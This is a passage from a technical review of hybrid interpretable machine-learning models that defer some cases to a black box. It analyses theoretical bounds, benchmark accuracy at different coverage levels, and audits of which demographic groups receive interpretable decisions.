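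1/2 − ln(|Hc| / |Hs|) / (2M(1 − e^(−ε))),

which is always below one half and approaches it as M grows. The limit of one half is a product of the proof, which requires an error rate below ε from each part separately, however few cases that part decides.

Ferry and colleagues take the area under the bound as the tolerance ε runs from 0 to 1, rather than fixing ε, and look for the coverage that minimizes it. They call this coverage the "sweet spot" and report that it moves in the same two directions. The area is a strange thing to minimize here because, with 10^18 simple models, nearly all of it comes from small tolerances at which the bound is far above 1 and so doesn't constrain the probability.

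### How much the bound supports

The paper calls its sweet-spot curves "mostly of theoretical interest" and warns that real experiments won't reproduce the exact values.

The assumption of a perfect hybrid fails on most real problems, including COMPAS, because some errors are unavoidable. The bound is also very loose for realistic black boxes. A forest of 100 of the small trees above can take about 10^1849 forms, counted tree by tree. At 50% coverage, the formula then requires roughly 170,000 training cases for the same 5% tolerance and 95% confidence, while the COMPAS data has 6,150 records.

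The covered region also has to be known before training. Otherwise, the theorem sums the bound over every candidate region, and any candidate with coverage near 0 or 1 adds at least 1 to that sum, which is enough to make it useless. The advantage of intermediate coverage therefore holds only when the region is fixed beforehand.

A more basic problem is that the theorem doesn't show that a hybrid generalizes better than its black box alone. At coverage 0, the bound becomes 1 + |Hc| × e^(−εM), which is trivial because it is above 1. The 1 comes from counting an untested simple model as a certain failure, although a model that never decides a case can't cause errors. Without the 1, the formula is the standard bound for the black box alone. In the first row of the table, that standard bound is about 10^−41 if the complex class contains a perfect model, while the hybrid's bound is about 4 × 10^−11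 at its tightest.

The toy grid supports hybrids more strongly than the theorem does, because it counts only the labels that the complex model must still assign outside the covered region. The theorem counts all |Hc| complex models, including those that differ only where the simple model makes the prediction. A proof that counted such models as one might show a real advantage for hybrids.

In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Ferry and colleagues write cautiously that the bound "indicates" a sweet spot, which "suggests" that sending cases to a simple model can act as regularization, meaning it can limit overfitting. They found that accuracy on COMPAS peaked at intermediate coverage, but the theorem is weak evidence about the cause. Their practical advice to train hybrids at a range of coverage levels and compare them doesn't depend on the theorem.

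### A guarantee for lists built one rule at a time

Frost and colleagues' theorem compares the list of rules from a fast algorithm with the best list that an unlimited search could find. It does not require a perfect model.

Suppose there is a reference list with k rules, coverage C and an error rate of r on the cases it covers. Nobody needs to know which rules are in it. The developer chooses two numbers u and v, with 0 < u < v < 1, and the algorithm works as follows:

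1. Consider every candidate rule that matches enough of the cases not yet covered. Enough means a share of at least uC/k of the whole dataset.
2. Add the candidate with the lowest error rate on those newly covered cases.
3. Repeat until the list covers a share of at least (1 − v)C of the whole dataset, and send everything else to the black box.

The theorem guarantees at most k/u rules, coverage of at least (1 − v)C, and an error rate of at most r/(v − u) on the covered cases. With u = 1/4 and v = 1/2, the list has at most four times as many rules as the reference list, at least half its coverage and at most four times its error rate.

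For example, suppose a reference list has three rules that cover 60% of the cases and is wrong on 2% of those. The algorithm considers only rules that match at least 5% of all cases, and it stops when it reaches 30% coverage. The theorem then guarantees at most 12 rules with an error rate of at most 8%. Six rules are always enough, since each covers at least 5% and the algorithm stops at 30%, but this tighter count appears only in the proof because the theorem states a simpler one.

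The example shows the whole argument for the error rate. We first rewrite the reference list so that no two of its rules match the same case. Until the algorithm stops, it has covered less than 30% of all cases, so at least 30% remain that the reference list would cover. Some reference rules may be too small to use because their remaining matches make up less than 5% of all cases, but there are only three rules, so these account for less than 15% in total. The remaining matches of the usable rules therefore make up at least 15% of all cases. The reference list's errors make up 2% of 60%, or 1.2% of all cases. Even if all of them fall within that 15%, the average error rate there is 1.2/15 = 8%. At least one usable rule must be at or below the average, and the algorithm picks the best rule available, so each rule it adds is wrong on at most 8% of its new cases.

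The same argument shows that the algorithm can't get stuck, because a large enough rule always exists until it stops.

Separate limits on length, coverage and errors are more useful than a limit on a combined score, because a list could reach a decent combined score by being short and accurate while covering almost nobody. An earlier method for sets of rules had a guarantee on a combined score, but Frost and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee each quantity individually.

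Each path from the top of a decision tree to a leaf can become one rule, so a tree with k leaves is equivalent to a list of k rules. The guarantee for the algorithm's list therefore also holds relative to the best deferring tree of that size.

### What the list guarantee leaves open

The rules in the new list can be more complicated than those in the reference list. To stop the reference rules from overlapping, the proof turns the second rule into "not rule 1, and rule 2", and so on, so the algorithm must search combinations of up to k of the original conditions. With 230 candidate conditions, there are about two million combinations of up to three, before allowing for "not". A list with four times as many rules, each up to three times as long, could be much harder to read than the reference list.

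The factor of four also makes the guarantee weak when the reference list isn't very accurate. For a yes-or-no prediction, choosing the more common answer for each rule already keeps the error rate at or below 50% on the training cases. So with u = 1/4 and v = 1/2, the guarantee is useful only if the reference list is wrong on less than 12.5% of the cases it covers. It is probably of little use on a task as noisy as COMPAS, where the hybrid from the first example was wrong in 32% of all cases.

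Other values of u and v give different trade-offs between coverage and error rate. With u = 0.1 and v = 0.9, the list's error rate is at most 1.25 times that of the reference list, but its coverage may be only a tenth as large. With u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the list keeps at least 80% of the reference list's coverage, but its error rate may be ten times as high.

Neither the algorithm nor the theorem involves the black box. The theorem guarantees the accuracy of the rules on covered cases, so the effect on the whole hybrid has to be calculated from the formula for the change in error, C × (r − b). If the list in the example stops at exactly 30% coverage with an error rate of 8%, the hybrid loses at most 2.4 points of accuracy, even if the black box is perfect on the covered cases. In their experiments, Frost and colleagues controlled the loss directly by keeping as many rules as they could while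 the hybrid's error on validation data stayed within half a point of the black box's.

All of these limits hold for the training data, and extending them to new cases takes the millions of records mentioned earlier.

### Trees grown without regard to deferral

Schwartz and colleagues prove their theorem about a different shortcut, CART-and-convert, which ignores deferral while it grows the tree. The theorem limits how much planning for deferral could reduce the error rate. If the black box errs evenly across regions and the tree is the best one possible without deferral, then at any level of coverage the converted tree's error rate is at most 12.5 percentage points above that of the best deferring tree.

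A small example reaches this limit exactly. It has 1,000 cases, of which 750 are yes and 250 are no, and a black box that is always right. The tree can use only one of two available questions.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 375 yes, 125 no | 500 yes, 0 no |
| Second group | 375 yes, 125 no | 250 yes, 250 no |
| Errors without deferral | 250 | 250 |
| Errors after deferring one group | 125 | 0 |

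Without deferral, the two trees are equally accurate, so a method that only counts errors could choose A. After deferring half the cases, A would make 125 errors and B would make none, a difference of 12.5 points.

The real CART algorithm would choose B, because it splits the data to produce groups with unmixed labels, not simply to reduce errors. The theorem assumes only that the finished tree has a low error rate, so it also covers tree-growing methods that are worse suited to deferral than CART.

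### Where the one-eighth comes from

Let R and R* be the error rates, without deferral, of the developer's tree and the best possible tree. Let z be the loss from deferring one case, which is the black box's error rate plus the deferral penalty. If the black box's error rate is the same in every leaf, z is too.

The converted tree can defer no decisions, for a loss of R, or all of them, for a loss of z. Its loss is therefore at most the smaller of R and z.

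The proof also needs a lower bound on the loss of the best deferring tree. The most common label in a leaf is wrong for at most half the cases there, so if z is below 1/2, a leaf's loss after deferral is at least 2z times its loss before. The reduction is greatest for a leaf with an error rate of 50%, whose loss falls from 1/2 to z. Without deferral, every tree has an error rate of at least R*, so the best deferring tree has a loss of at least 2zR*.

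The gap between the two is then at most min(R, z) − 2zR*. It grows with z until z reaches R, and shrinks after that. At z = R it equals

R − 2RR* = R(1 − 2R*).

If the grown tree is the best one, R and R* are equal and the limit is R(1 − 2R). This limit is largest at R = 1/4, where it is 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. For a tree with an error rate of 10% or 40%, it is 8 percentage points.

This argument compares objective values at a given penalty. A second step turns it into a comparison at a given coverage, using the fact that each penalty corresponds to a straight line touching the curve of best trade-offs. This step assumes that two versions of a tree can be mixed, so a developer who wants one fixed tree may do somewhat worse at coverage levels that no penalty value produces.

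The worst case rises slowly if the grown tree isn't optimal. It goes from 12.5 to 13.5 points if the tree's error rate is 2 points above the best, and to 15.1 if it is 5 points above. Any mistakes in deciding which leaves should defer add to these figures.

The converted tree has an error rate of R before it defers anything, and no tree's error rate can go below zero, so the gap can't exceed R even without the theorem. The theorem lowers this limit by 2RR*, which is very little for trees that are already accurate. At an error rate of 25%, the limit falls from 25 points to 12.5, but at 10% it falls only from 10 points to 8, and at 5% from 5 to 4.5.

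### When the black box errs unevenly

The theorem adds a further amount for uneven black-box errors. In a given tree, each leaf where the black box's error rate is above its overall average contributes the excess multiplied by the share of cases in that leaf. The measure of unevenness is the largest sum of these contributions that any allowed tree could produce.

Suppose a black box is wrong on 10% of all cases, and some tree could split the cases into two halves on which the black box is wrong 18% and 2% of the time. The first half's error rate is 8 points above the overall rate, so the unevenness is at least 4 points. A converted tree with an error rate of 10% would then have a limit of 8 + 4 = 12 points, which is worse than the obvious limit of 10. In general, the bound is no better than the obvious limit once the unevenness reaches 2RR*. This threshold is 12.5 points for a tree with an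 error rate of 25%, but only 2 points for one with an error rate of 10%.

The effect appears in an artificial dataset that Schwartz and colleagues built to defeat CART-and-convert. The black box is always right on half the cases and guesses on the other half, so its overall error rate is 25%. Where it guesses, its error rate is 50%, an excess of 25 points. The unevenness is therefore 12.5 points, which doubles the worst-case limit from 12.5 to 25 points.

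Perfect evenness is unlikely on real data unless the black box makes almost no mistakes, because some cases are harder than others for every model. But an accurate black box can't be very uneven. If its overall error rate is e, its unevenness is at most e(1 − e), which is reached when the tree isolates every mistake. For example, a black box that is wrong on 3% of cases has an unevenness of at most 2.9 points.

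There is also evidence that deferred cases tend to be ones where the black box is weak. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the black box's test error on deferred cases can be more than ten times the simple model's on the cases it keeps. Some of that difference is expected, since the deferred cases are the hard ones, but the paper also describes a selection effect. Where a black box has overfit, its training errors are misleadingly low and a simple model can't match them, so training sends those cases to the black box. The black box then does worse on new cases than the training data suggested.

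This matters for the theorem because the unevenness on new cases may be larger than it looks in training, and the choice of leaves to defer may be worse. A simple partial remedy for the second problem is to choose those leaves using cases that the black box wasn't trained on.

In practice, the gap seems to be far smaller than the theorem allows. On 15 real datasets, methods that take deferral into account and methods that don't were within 0.6 points of one another on average, while the theorem allows gaps 20 times as large. The theorem can therefore only be part of the explanation.

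### Choosing a coverage level

None of these results gives developers a coverage target. Only the bound from Ferry and colleagues implies a best coverage, and that value depends on both the problem and how loose the proof is.

The guarantee from Frost and colleagues applies to a coverage level chosen in advance, and it weakens as that level rises. To guarantee 30% coverage with v = 1/2, the developer compares the result with the best list at 60% coverage. To guarantee 60% with the same v, the reference list would have to cover 120% of the cases, which is impossible. The developer must therefore lower v to 0.4 or less, which puts the error factor 1/(v − u) above 2.5 even with a reference list that covers everyone. At 90% coverage, the factor is above 10. The guarantee is therefore most useful to someone who wants rules for a modest, easy part of the population.

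The theorem from Schwartz and colleagues holds for all coverage levels simultaneously. A developer can therefore grow one tree, compare the accuracy at several levels of deferral, and then choose a level. The theorem limits how much accuracy a tree grown specifically for that level could have added.

The three results also don't compare the hybrid with its own black box, which is the comparison that matters for free coverage. The two guarantees for fast methods compare one hybrid with another, or one list of rules with another, and the generalization bound is trivial when the black box works alone. So far, only experiments can measure how much coverage a dataset allows before accuracy falls.

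## Benchmark tests of accuracy at different levels of coverage

In published experiments, free coverage ranges from 10% of cases to all of them, because of both real differences between tasks and differences in how researchers ran the tests. Several of the highest figures come from datasets where most people have the same outcome, so a system can score well by giving everyone the same answer.

### Measuring a frontier

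To measure a frontier, researchers train a hybrid many times with different penalties or coverage limits, then plot each trained model's coverage and accuracy. The frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures.

The data used to choose models should be separate from the data used to report their accuracy. Ferry and colleagues trained on 60% of each dataset, found the frontier on another 20%, and tested the models from that frontier on the remaining 20%. Wang's earlier tests had only a training set and a test set, and the reported free coverage appears to be the largest value found on the test set.

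A maximum found this way tends to be too high. Suppose a test set has 800 cases, and exactly one of the hybrid and the black box is right on 40 of them. If the hybrid is truly half a percentage point less accurate, it should be right on 18 of those 40 cases and the black box on 22. By chance, the hybrid will still match or beat the black box about 32% of the time. With five independent hybrids like this, the chance that at least one shows no loss of accuracy is about 85%. Models from the same sweep share many rules, so they aren't independent and the real chance is lower, but the maximum still tends to be too high.

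Averaging accuracy over all coverage levels summarizes a frontier in a single number. Pan and colleagues train their Companion Rule Lists to maximize this average, and they also used it to compare methods on eight datasets. With a random forest as the black box, their lists had the highest average on seven of the eight, beating the better of two ordinary rule-list methods by 0.4 to 1.1 points. The ordinary methods built their lists without using the black box's predictions.

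The average is useful for comparing methods on one dataset, but it doesn't show the shape of the frontier. A hybrid whose accuracy holds up to 80% coverage and then drops sharply can have the same average as one whose accuracy falls steadily as coverage increases.

### Free coverage in 2019

Wang measured free coverage on five datasets. The tasks were to predict delinquency from a survey of 4,023 young people about their exposure to violence, default among 30,000 credit card customers, reoffending among 11,645 released prisoners, hospital readmission for about 100,000 diabetes patients, and whether each of 1,000 Yelp reviews was positive. AdaBoost and XGBoost, two of the black boxes, combine many decision trees trained one after another. The LSTM is a neural network that processes a review word by word.

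| Black box | Juvenile | Credit default | Recidivism | Diabetes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82% | 91% | 82% | 10% | – |
| AdaBoost | 61% | 89% | 79% | 26% | – |
| XGBoost | 78% | 90% | 65% | 20% | – |
| LSTM | – | – | – | – | 43% |

No hybrid in the table has more than five rules. The 78% for the juvenile data comes from a single rule. It predicts no delinquency unless the young person answered yes to any of three questions: whether family or friends had ever attacked them with a weapon, whether their friends had hit or threatened someone for no reason, and whether their friends had broken in somewhere to steal.

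The Yelp hybrid labels a review positive if it contains a word such as "good", "great" or "delicious", and otherwise negative if it contains a word such as "bland" or "worst". A review saying that the food wasn't good therefore counts as positive. The hybrid still matched the LSTM, but the LSTM was a weak baseline, trained on only 800 reviews and right 76% of the time. The test set had 200 reviews, too few to detect a drop in accuracy of a point or two.

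Free coverage can also be unstable. AdaBoost and XGBoost were both 90% accurate on the juvenile data, yet one had 61% free coverage and the other 78%. Small differences in accuracy can produce gaps like this when the frontier is nearly flat. If accuracy falls by 0.1 points for every ten points of added coverage, a black box that scores 0.2 points higher has 20 points less free coverage. On a juvenile test set of about 800 people, 0.2 points is fewer than two people. Allowing a small fixed loss, such as half a point, keeps a single test case from determining whether a model qualifies, though the measure remains sensitive to small differences in accuracy.

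### Rules that answer a week earlier

Wang also applied the method to 51,228 medical crowdfunding campaigns from October 2016 to June 2018. The task was to predict failure, which meant raising less than 10% of the target. A neural network that used the first week of views, shares and donations was right 96% of the time. The rules could use only information available at launch, such as the patient's age, the target amount and the length of the appeal.

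One hybrid with seven rules had a coverage of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.77, 19 points lower than the network's accuracy. Dividing this loss by the coverage shows that the rules' error rate on the covered campaigns was about 23 points higher than the network's would have been.

Readability accounts for only part of that loss, because the rules also used a week less data. Testing a black box on launch information alone would show how much each factor contributed, but Wang doesn't report such a test. An early warning may justify some loss of accuracy, since a family that expects to fall short can look for money elsewhere. Campaigns that no rule covers have to wait a week for the network's prediction.

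Some of the seven rules look doubtful. One predicts failure for every campaign launched before the 18th of the month, which would be more than half of them if launches were spread evenly. Another predicts failure for certain campaigns launched before the 6th, but the first rule already covers these, so it never changes a prediction. A third predicts failure for every campaign launched in June. The data end in June 2018, so that rule may partly reflect campaigns that had little time to raise money.

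### Comparison with the commonest label

A rule with no conditions matches everyone and gives them all the most common label, so its coverage is 100% and its accuracy is the share of people who have that label.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients are healthy and 50 are ill, and a black box flags 40 patients, of whom 25 are ill. It makes 15 false alarms and misses 25 ill patients, for an accuracy of 96%. An empty rule that predicts "healthy" for everyone is right for 95% of them. Replacing the black box with the empty rule raises coverage from 0 to 100% and lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but the system no longer identifies any ill patients. If a training objective adds a penalty of 0.03 for full deferral to the black box, the empty rule gets the lower (better) value, because its error rate of 0.050 plus a small penalty for one rule is less than the black box's 0.040 + 0.030.

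If a black box is only slightly more accurate than always predicting the most common label, high coverage with little loss of accuracy is easy to get. Wang doesn't report how common each label is, but other sources do for four of the five datasets. For the juvenile data, Pan and colleagues' published rule list implies that about 14% of the young people were delinquent. In the public credit data, about 22% of customers default. The Yelp set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. In the public diabetes data, about 46% of patients return to hospital at some point and 11% within 30 days. Wang's black boxes were right 64% of the time on the diabetes task, which suggests that the task was to predict any return, since always predicting no return within 30 days would be right 89% of the time.

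| Dataset | Commonest label | Best black box | Highest free coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 78% | 82% | 91% |
| Juvenile | 86% | 91% | 82% |
| Diabetes readmission | 54% | 64% | 26% |
| Yelp | 50% | 76% | 43% |

The black box adds least accuracy on the two datasets with the highest free coverage. Wang's rules still do better than an empty rule, which would lose four or five points on these datasets. But on the credit data, where free coverage is 91%, the black box is only four points more accurate than predicting that everyone will pay.

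The averages over all coverage levels need the same check. If a random forest has 90.4% accuracy on the juvenile data, as in Wang and Lin's tests, and a growing random share of cases goes to an empty rule instead, accuracy falls in a straight line from 90.4% to 86%, averaging about 88%. The two ordinary rule-list methods averaged 88.7% and 88.4% on this dataset, barely better than using an empty rule. Companion Rule Lists averaged 89.8%.

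Schwartz and colleagues tested two datasets that are even more lopsided. In one, 6.9% of NASA flight software modules are defective, and in the other, 6.1% of patients have thyroid disease. All their tree methods reached full coverage on both, with accuracies of 93.1% and 93.9%. Those are exactly the shares of the most common label, as expected if the trees predicted "no" in every case. The random forests were right 93.1% and 92.6% of the time, so by the usual definition free coverage on both datasets is 100%. Schwartz and colleagues warn that deferral has little benefit on data like this.

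A bank dataset that Frost and colleagues used is also lopsided. The task is to predict which clients will accept an offer, and 88.7% turn it down. Their mammogram example more clearly beats the baseline of always predicting the most common label, which would be right only about 54% of the time. At 63% coverage, the hybrid was right 79% of the time, within one point of the neural network alone.

In some hybrids, the rules are informative but can predict only one label. Wang and Lin show a hybrid for Adult Income with two rules, both of which predict an income below $50,000. The rules cover 71.6% of the test cases, and the hybrid's accuracy is 85.0%, compared with 85.6% for AdaBoost alone. The rules identify people who are unlikely to earn more, but every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. The single juvenile rule has the same limitation, because only the black box can predict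 delinquency.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is rare. In Wang and Lin's data on cardiovascular disease, 8.5% of 12,907 patients developed the disease, so an empty rule that predicts no one will develop it would be right 91.5% of the time. They therefore plotted coverage against AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease a higher score than one who doesn't. An empty rule has an AUC of 0.5 because it gives everyone the same score. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.766.

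### Employment, income and reoffending

Ferry and colleagues ran a more careful test on three datasets: COMPAS, Adult Income, and ACS Employment, which records whether 203,358 people in Texas had a job. They used random forests, AdaBoost and gradient-boosted trees as black boxes, and averaged the results over five random splits of each dataset.

On Adult Income and ACS Employment, HybridCORELS matched the accuracy of each of the three black boxes at about 70% coverage. This is unlikely to be luck, because Ferry and colleagues did not use the test cases to choose models, and each test set was large, with about 9,800 people for Adult Income and 40,700 for ACS Employment. Always predicting the most common label can't explain the Adult Income result either, since that would be right about 76% of the time, while good black boxes are right about 86% of the time.

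They also show one model for ACS Employment from each of four methods, all from the same split and with AdaBoost as the black box.

| Method | Rules | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Rule Sets | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion Rule List | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |

These are the models with the highest test accuracy between 60% and 80% coverage, so the figures slightly overstate every method's accuracy. With 40,700 test cases, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is small enough to show that Hybrid Rule Sets is less accurate than the others here, but too large to rank the other three, whose rules are also similar. All three lists predict, for example, that older women have no job and that heads of household without a disability have one. The rules-first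 version did worse than the other methods on this dataset above 85% coverage.

On COMPAS, some hybrids were more accurate than the black box alone, mainly when Ferry and colleagues trained the rules first. They describe the peak at intermediate coverage as consistent, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the larger datasets that coverage can increase without reducing accuracy. A COMPAS test set has 1,230 people, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Each frontier also includes up to 12 coverage levels but only one standalone black box, so the best hybrid would often be more accurate even if coverage had no effect. Averaging over five splits reduces the noise, although the splits all draw on the same records.

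A real improvement is still plausible, because a complex model can easily overfit a dataset this small and noisy. Someone could check by choosing a coverage level in advance and testing it on new records.

### Trees on 15 datasets

Schwartz and colleagues tested their trees on a wider range of tasks, from predicting heart disease to detecting forged banknotes. They averaged the results over 15 of their 20 datasets, leaving out three artificial problems on which ordinary tree-growing methods are known to fail and two datasets that were too large for the exact search, PI-Branches.

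Schwartz and colleagues calculated an overall score for each method. At every level of coverage, they took the most accurate tree with at least that much coverage on the test set, then averaged the accuracies. The scores ranged from 84.84 for CART-and-convert to 85.44 for PI-CART, a difference of 0.60 points. Choosing trees by their test results inflates the scores of all the methods, so they also chose trees using only the training data, taking the most accurate one that covered at least 25%, 50% or 75% of the training cases. The table shows the results for PI-Branches, with test coverage averaged from their results for each dataset.

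| Minimum coverage in training | Average test coverage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 86.08% |
| 50% | 70% | 85.36% |
| 75% | 88% | 84.13% |

The black boxes averaged 86.9% accuracy, so the trees lost about 0.8, 1.5 and 2.7 points at the three coverage levels. Always predicting the most common label would average 67.1%, so even at the highest level the hybrids kept about 86% of the black boxes' advantage over that baseline.

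Reading 86.08% as the accuracy at 25% coverage would underestimate the trees, because the penalties often skipped the lower coverage levels. The software and thyroid datasets, which have full coverage, also raise the average coverage. Without them, the three test coverages would be about 51%, 66% and 86%.

Each dataset had only one split into training and test data, and some of the test sets were tiny. The largest difference between methods was on a dataset of 208 sonar signals, where scores ranged from 66.9 to 77.9. On ten of the 15 datasets, all the methods scored within 1.2 points of one another.

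Schwartz and colleagues also compared their trees with the decision lists of Frost and colleagues. Frost and colleagues had compared only one list with one tree, each as large as it could be without losing more than half a point of accuracy, and the lists did better. But a list and a tree chosen this way differ in both coverage and accuracy. On a dataset of spam emails, for instance, the list covered considerably more cases and was slightly less accurate. When Schwartz and colleagues compared whole frontiers at equal coverage, on 13 datasets with ten splits each, the trees were 0.6 to 1.0 points more accurate on average. Nearly all of that advantage came from small datasets. On the four largest, with more than 10,000 records each, no difference was above 0.4 points.

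### Bird photographs

People can't make sense of rules about individual pixels, so hybrids for images need features that people can name. Schwartz and colleagues used CUB-200, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 named concepts such as a black bill or a grey back. A neural network estimates which concepts are present in each photograph. A decision tree with up to eight levels of questions uses these yes-or-no answers to name the species, or defers to a second neural network that works directly from the pixels.

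At 57% coverage, this hybrid matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model, which also estimates the concepts first but then uses a small neural network with about 60,000 parameters to choose the species. That network receives a score for each concept, which carries more information than a yes or no.

The 57% coverage figure comes from a comparison with the concept model, not with the black box that handles the deferred photographs. Concept models tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, so the coverage possible without losing accuracy relative to the black box is probably lower.

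With about 59 photographs per species, an empty rule that always predicts the most common species would be right only about 0.5% of the time. A leaf that predicts one species can't correctly cover much more than that share of the photographs, so the tree probably needs around a hundred leaves to reach 57%. In the juvenile data, one rule was enough for 78%. A person checking a single photograph still reads at most eight questions, but reading the whole tree takes much more work.

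In one example, the tree classifies a Green Kingfisher correctly but defers a photograph of a Belted Kingfisher. The two birds get the same answers to the first four questions and differ on the question about a grey back. A neural network supplies the answers, so the tree can describe a bird wrongly even when it identifies the right species.

### Why free coverage varies between tasks

The software and thyroid data reached full coverage because the black box was barely more accurate than an empty rule, so there was little accuracy to lose. But the size of the black box's advantage does not fully explain how accuracy changes with coverage. In Wang and Lin's tests, the best black box beat the best simple model by similar margins on Adult Income (1.2 points) and a dataset of police stops in New York (1.6 points). Yet the Adult Income frontier stayed almost flat up to 50% coverage, while the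 police frontier fell steadily from the start.

The difference depends on which cases the black box handles better. If its advantage is spread evenly over all cases, every increase in coverage lowers accuracy, so free coverage is zero. If the whole advantage lies in 20% of the cases, and simple rules can recognize the other 80%, free coverage is 80%. The juvenile data is close to the second situation, as a four-rule list from Pan and colleagues shows. The last column multiplies each rule's share of cases by the difference in accuracy.

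| Rule | Share of cases | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0.00 |
| Second | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.24 |
| Third | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.37 |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 0.49 |

The first rule covers most of the young people without any loss of accuracy. The fourth rule covers 2.6% of them and accounts for nearly half of the total loss of 1.1 points.

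Diabetes readmission looks like the opposite case. Its black boxes are wrong about a third of the time, and short rules can match them on at most a quarter of the patients. Perhaps this is because many weak signals affect every patient's risk, so a rule that uses two or three of them leaves out relevant information about almost every patient. Wang and Lin also found a steady decline in accuracy on a dataset about whether drivers accept coupons, where the best black box was right 77.4% of the time and the best simple model 67.8%.

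The form of the readable model matters too. On four of Schwartz and colleagues' datasets, the black box is 31 to 35 points better than an empty rule. The table shows the PI-Branches trees chosen to cover at least 75% of the training cases.

| Task | Black box's accuracy | Hybrid's accuracy | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a member of Congress, from 16 votes | 96.2% | 96.2% | 85.5% |
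| Malignant or benign breast mass | 95.9% | 95.9% | 88.3% |
| Spam or genuine email | 94.7% | 83.9% | 75.5% |
| Whether X has won at tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 86.5% | 94.4% |

Tic-tac-toe has eight ways to get three in a row, so eight rules with three conditions each, plus a default answer of "no", would classify every board correctly. A tree has to repeat many of the same tests on different branches, and the training objective penalizes every leaf. The ten-point loss in accuracy comes from using a small tree for a problem that suits a list of rules.

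The spam trees could only split each feature at its median, while the black box used the exact values. In the separate comparison with decision lists, Schwartz and colleagues gave the readable models exact values and tuned their size for each dataset. Both lists and trees then averaged between 94% and 95% over the frontier, compared with about 87% for the restricted trees. The low free coverage in the restricted test was therefore mostly due to limits on the trees, rather than to patterns in spam that a readable model can't capture.

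## Audits of who receives the interpretable decisions

Simple rules handle the cases they can predict well, and those cases are rarely spread evenly across a population. Two audits from 2026 found that some groups get interpretable decisions much more often than others. Developers can close most of the gap during training with little loss of accuracy, but it's less clear that they should always aim for equal coverage.

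### Coverage group by group

A hybrid with 60% overall coverage might cover 60% of each of two groups of equal size, or 80% of one and 40% of the other. With the 80–40 split, people in the less covered group are three times as likely to have their case decided by the black box (60% against 20%).

Jabbar Zare and colleagues call this gap Interpretability Coverage Disparity, or ICD. If IC is the share of a group's members who fall in the covered region, then

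ICD = highest IC of any group − lowest IC of any group.

The 80–40 split has an ICD of 0.4. Like coverage itself, ICD doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right.

ICD uses only the highest and lowest coverage, even when there are three or more groups. Coverages of 80%, 78% and 40% give the same ICD as coverages of 80%, 42% and 40%, although one group lags in the first case and two lag in the second. Jabbar Zare and colleagues therefore also report each group's coverage.

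High overall coverage limits the difference in coverage between two groups of equal size. At 90% overall, the widest possible gap is 100% for one group and 80% for the other. But if a minority makes up 10% of the population, a hybrid with the same overall coverage could give interpretable decisions to everyone in the majority and nobody in the minority.

Checking one attribute at a time can also miss a gap. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, make this point about the stability of post-hoc explanations, and it applies equally to coverage. Here is an invented example with four groups of equal size:

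| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 40% |
| White | 40% | 80% |

Coverage is 60% for each race and each gender, so ICD is zero on both attributes, but Black men get interpretable decisions twice as often as Black women. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave combinations of attributes for future work.

Combined groups are often small, which makes their coverage hard to estimate. In a group of 100 people with 60% coverage, the margin of error is about 10 points. Since ICD is the largest difference between any two groups, this noise tends to raise it. Popoola and Sheppard handle the same problem in their stability measure by pulling the estimates for small groups toward the average.

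### When equally good models disagree about a person

Many hybrids can reach nearly the same accuracy on the same data. One may cover a defendant whom another defers, and the developer may have no strong reason to prefer either.

Interpretability Coverage Arbitrariness, or ICA, measures this disagreement for one person. Let f be the share of near-equally accurate models that cover the person. Then

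ICA = 1 − 2 × |f − 1/2|.

If half of the models cover someone, f is 0.5 and the score is 1, the maximum. If 90% cover the person, the score is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The score is also 0.2 if 10% cover the person, because the other 90% defer and the level of agreement is the same. Doubling the share of models on the minority side is a simpler way to get the same score.

The score reflects only which part of the system handles the case. All the models might make the same prediction about the person, but only some would provide a readable reason for it.

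### How the audit collected its models

Jabbar Zare and colleagues audited four training methods: Hybrid Rule Sets, Companion Rule Lists and the two versions of HybridCORELS. They used the COMPAS, Adult Income and ACS Employment datasets and compared groups by age, gender and race. On COMPAS, the age groups were 18–25, 26–29, and 30 or over.

For each method, they chose ten settings meant to produce a wide range of coverage levels. For each setting, they trained one model on the original training data and 1,000 more on bootstrap resamples, for a total of 10,010 models per method. A bootstrap resample is a dataset of the same size drawn at random from the original with replacement, so some records appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The black box was always a random forest, with a new random seed for each resample.

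After removing duplicates, they sorted the models into four ranges of training coverage and kept those with at least 99% of the best training accuracy in their range. For example, if the best model in a range had a training accuracy of 70%, the others needed at least 69.3%. They then measured ICD and ICA on held-out data.

This procedure only approximates the full set of good models. Each training run returns the best hybrid it finds, so the collection leaves out any hybrid that is always nearly as good but never the best. For some simple models, such as small decision trees, researchers can list every near-best model. That isn't feasible for hybrids, because the best rules often depend on the black box, and training could have produced many different black boxes. An f of 0.5 therefore means that half of the models in this collection cover the person, and the share among all good models could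 be different.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues argue that their collection includes a substantial portion of the relevant models, because the number of models that qualify levels off as they loosen the accuracy requirement. But that number would level off even if the collection missed many relevant models, since once the requirement admits every trained model, loosening it further can't add any.

### Large gaps in the middle range

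The audit found substantial disparities in nearly every combination of method, dataset and attribute. In several cases ICD came close to 1, meaning the model covered almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another.

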